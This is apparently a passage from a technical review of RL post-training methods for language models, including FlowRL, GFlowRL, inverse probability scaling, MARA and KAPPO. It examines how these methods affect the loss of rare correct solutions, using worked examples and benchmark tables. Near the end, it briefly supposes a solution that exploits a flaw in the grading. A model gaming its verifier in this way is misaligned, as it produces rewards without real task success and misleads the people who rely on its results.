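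Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of 16 attempts at each AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5. FlowRL scored 2.28, PPO 1.31 and GRPO 1.23. Human judges, on a scale from 1 to 3, gave them 2.45, 1.67 and 1.42. Both sets of judges rated all the attempts, correct or not, and even the larger FlowRL model failed more than three-quarters of the time. The scores therefore mostly reflect the variety of unsuccessful approaches and do not establish that FlowRL keeps more correct solutions. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL's lead over PPO was no larger with 16 attempts (1.8 points) than with one (2.3 points), although a model with more varied correct solutions might be expected to gain more from extra attempts.

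### GFlowRL and the partition function

FlowRL's second network turns out to be unnecessary. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced its estimate of log Z with random draws from a normal distribution, and the average score on the six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned estimate. The theory of baselines predicts roughly this result, because log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt and so adds nothing to the average gradient, apart from an effect of the division by length.

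Zhu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, because removing the partition function lowered the AIME 2024 score from 15.4% to 9.8%. Changing the network from three layers to five lowered the score almost as much, to 10.5%, yet they describe the effect of depth as minimal. Differences of this size between single runs are weak evidence for either conclusion.

GFlowRL estimates log Z from the group itself, by averaging κR(y) − log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the G responses. Write ℓ_i for the log-ratio log [π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)]. Without the division by length and the clipping, the factor that multiplies ∇log π(y_i) in the update is then proportional to

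κ(R_i − mean R) − (ℓ_i − mean ℓ).

This is the advantage that a group-mean baseline produces when the KL penalty is part of the reward. GFlowRL is therefore close to a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and puts the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO does. Liu and colleagues describe the method as matching a distribution, and its ideal endpoint is indeed FlowRL's target. But the algebra shows that one update can fit both descriptions, so we can infer little about which solutions survive from whether a method is called "matching" or "maximising".

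GFlowRL averaged 40.9% on the six benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter model. Without its limit on unusually large errors in the balance equation, it averaged 37.0%, so that limit accounts for most of its 5.3-point lead over FlowRL. The sharpness of the target mattered much less. In shorter runs with κ set between 1 and 15, the average ranged from 36.4% to 38.2%.

GFlowRL also trains large models on which FlowRL failed to converge. On a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GFlowRL raised the average from 81.3% to 83.4% in 30 steps, while GRPO raised it to 82.4% in 100 steps. A judge model scored the variety of responses at 3.93 for GFlowRL, 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO. GFlowRL and FlowRL have the same target apart from its sharpness, so the target cannot explain why GFlowRL scores so much higher than FlowRL.

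### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

Sinha and colleagues change which mix of correct solutions is optimal. Their inverse probability scaling (IPS) divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome, treated as a constant. In their simplified model, the logit of outcome i then changes at the rate

R_i − p_i Σ R_k.

In the seating problem, the rewards of A and B add up to 2. A's logit therefore starts to rise at a rate of 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and B's at 0.8, compared with 0.2 and 0.05 under plain expected reward. The probabilities stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the model would use A and B half the time each.

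IPS-GRPO estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct responses by A, one by B and four wrong ones. The scaled rewards are 8/3 for each response by A, 8 for the one by B and 0 for the rest. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +0.26 for A, +2.32 for B and −0.77 for the wrong responses. Ordinary GRPO would give all four correct responses +1.00.

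Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO and FlowRL both ended up in one of the four, while IPS-GRPO reached all of them. FlowRL's stated target would not favour one of these regions unless the reference policy already did, so the result suggests that its training can fail to reach its own target. They also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers that a program can list. The table gives the average share of valid answers found over five runs:

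| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These results are the strongest evidence that the learning signal causes the loss of rare solutions, because IPS-GRPO changes only GRPO's rewards. FlowRL, presented as a remedy for concentration, found fewer answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

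IPS also helped a model that proposes drug molecules. On one task, the model found 7,371 different molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 5,695 for the established method REINVENT. With a stricter threshold, the model found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. REINVENT is a different algorithm from GRPO, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling.

The method is seriously limited for mathematics because someone has to define what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the final answer, A and B count as the same outcome because both give the same number. All correct responses in a group then get the same scaled reward, so IPS-GRPO gives exactly the same advantages as GRPO. Preserving B would require a program or judge that recognises which method a response uses. Sinha and colleagues observed that even on the grid, the policy settled on a few paths to each outcome.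 They also note that IPS does not directly apply to PPO, whose updates depend on a critic's predictions instead of observed frequencies.

When rewards are graded, a target proportional to reward can also put most of the probability on near misses. Suppose A and B each receive a reward of 1, and 100 different near misses each receive 0.1. The rewards add up to 12, so the ideal IPS policy would produce a fully correct solution only a sixth of the time.

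### Bonuses for improbable correct responses

GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which keeps the KL-regularised objective but raises the rewards of good responses that are less probable. In the seating problem with β = 0.04, raising B's reward by about 0.055, as calculated earlier, would make A and B equally common.

The bonus depends on the probability of a text, which is an imperfect guide to how rare its method is. A correct response in odd wording can be much less probable than one that uses the same solution in standard wording. If it were a million times less probable, it would need a bonus of 0.55, with β = 0.04, to become equally common. Such a bonus would encourage the odd wording even if B never appeared.

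Lochab and colleagues' Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) has a similar difficulty. It aims for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over correct responses. That policy gives A and B equal probability if each is a single response, but if four times as many correct responses use A as use B, the ratio of A to B stays at four to one.

### Training for pass@k

A different proposal is to make pass@k the training objective. For a single prompt, its gradient is

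k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

On that prompt, the factor in front of ∇p changes the speed of training but not the mixes of A and B that the policy passes through, just as GRPO's division does. With several prompts, it also changes the balance between them. The table compares the weights that different objectives give to a small gain in the success rate:

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, very large groups | pass@4 | pass@8 |
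|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.0005 | under 0.0001 |

GRPO and pass@k objectives both favour hard prompts over medium ones, but pass@k objectives almost ignore prompts that the model already solves reliably.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the optimum when the objective also includes a KL penalty. It has the usual form, π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) up to a constant, except that each prompt has its own effective coefficient,

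β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)],

where p* is the success rate at the optimum. Equal rewards still preserve the reference model's ratio of A to B. With β = 0.1, the optimum for pass@4 uses A 57% of the time and B 14%, and fails 28% of the time. The optimum for a single attempt would fail only about once in 22,000 responses. The pass@4 optimum tolerates frequent failures because four attempts already succeed 99.3% of the time.

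This tolerance can protect B indirectly. Under gradient ascent, the ratio of A to B becomes extreme only when few failures remain, and training for pass@k weakens the pressure on a prompt before that point. However, stopping training earlier could have the same effect on that prompt.

The optimum also shows how to train for pass@k with an ordinary algorithm. Matrenok and colleagues' method, KAPPO, samples 30 responses per prompt from the starting model, estimates the success rate and calculates either a fixed reward multiplier or a separate KL coefficient for that prompt. For 7,500 mathematics problems, the sampling took about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. An earlier algorithm, PKPO, needs at least k new responses per prompt at every step. One version of KAPPO needs only a single new response and performed about as well as PKPO on a validation set.

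The estimates are rough for the hardest prompts. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem produces no correct response in 30 attempts 74% of the time. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the calculated optimal success rate is zero if the starting model gets none of the 30 attempts right and about 55% if it gets one right.

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on the MATH dataset and tested them on AIME 2026, whose problems came out after both models. Training for a single attempt usually gave the largest gain in pass@1, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts allowed in evaluation grew. Training for two or four attempts usually gave a smaller gain in pass@1 but did better when many attempts were allowed. The same pattern appeared in programming, where the reward was the share of tests passed. The researchers conclude that KAPPO encourages diverse reasoning, but they measured only success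 over many attempts, not the number of different solutions to each problem.

### When GRPO cancels the correction

KAPPO's multiplier has no effect if a trainer applies it to 0/1 rewards before GRPO's normalisation. As Matrenok and colleagues point out, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor shared by the whole group, so halving the reward for an easy prompt leaves its advantages unchanged. A trainer can keep the effect by multiplying the advantages after normalisation, as F-GRPO does, by removing the division, or by varying the KL coefficient between prompts. With graded rewards, KAPPO transforms the rewards nonlinearly, which the division doesn't cancel.

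A correction that treats A and B differently can also have no effect if the group is small. In groups of two, IPS-GRPO gives the same advantages as GRPO. If both responses are wrong, or both are correct by the same solution, their scaled rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. If one uses A and the other B, each solution has a frequency of one half, so the scaled rewards are equal and the advantages are again zero. If only one response is correct, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the scaled reward is.

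In larger groups, the correction still cancels whenever all the correct responses use the same solution. If B has a probability of 10%, 43% of groups of eight contain no response that uses B, and those groups update the policy exactly as GRPO would. This happens more often as B becomes rarer, so the protection weakens as the risk of losing B grows.

The ablation by Sinha and colleagues fits this account. On the causal graphs, IPS-GRPO found 17.6% of the valid answers with groups of four, slightly more than GRPO's 16.0%. With groups of eight, it found 27.5% or 42.0%, depending on the smallest frequency it allowed. Larger groups did not consistently help, because rare outcomes then received very large rewards that destabilised training.

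Normalisation can also exaggerate a small bonus. Suppose a MARA-style bonus raises B's reward from 1 to 1.055. In the group with three correct responses by A, one by B and four wrong ones, the advantages are +0.97 for A and +1.08 for B, so the bonus has little effect. In a group with seven correct responses by A and one by B, the advantages are −0.38 for A and +2.65 for B for any positive bonus, as in the near-ties described earlier. Tuning the bonus therefore doesn't control its effect in such groups unless the trainer also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

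### When several solutions are worth having

Keeping B has a cost if B works less often than A. Suppose that on new problems A works 80% of the time and B 50%, independently of each other, and that repeating a solution that does not work never helps. With several attempts, a checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. The success rates are then:

| Mix of solutions | One attempt | Four attempts |
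|---|---|---|
| A only | 80% | 80% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 74% | 86% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 65% | 87% |

A alone is best for a user who takes the first answer. A programmer who can run four attempts against a set of tests benefits from B, but the four-to-one mix already provides nearly all of that benefit. Methods that force an even split would lower this model's single-attempt success by a further nine points and raise its four-attempt success by about one point.

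An even spread makes more sense when the goal is to find many different solutions, as in drug discovery, where chemists want many candidate molecules because most will fail later tests. It also helps guard against a faulty verifier, because if A turns out to exploit a flaw in the grading, a model that has kept B can still solve the problem legitimately.

In all three mixes, the choice of solution doesn't depend on the problem. In this example, a model that could match the solution to the problem would succeed on its first attempt 90% of the time, a higher rate than any of the mixes reaches in four attempts. Such a model would also have a higher expected reward than one that always uses A, provided that the training problems include enough that only B can solve.
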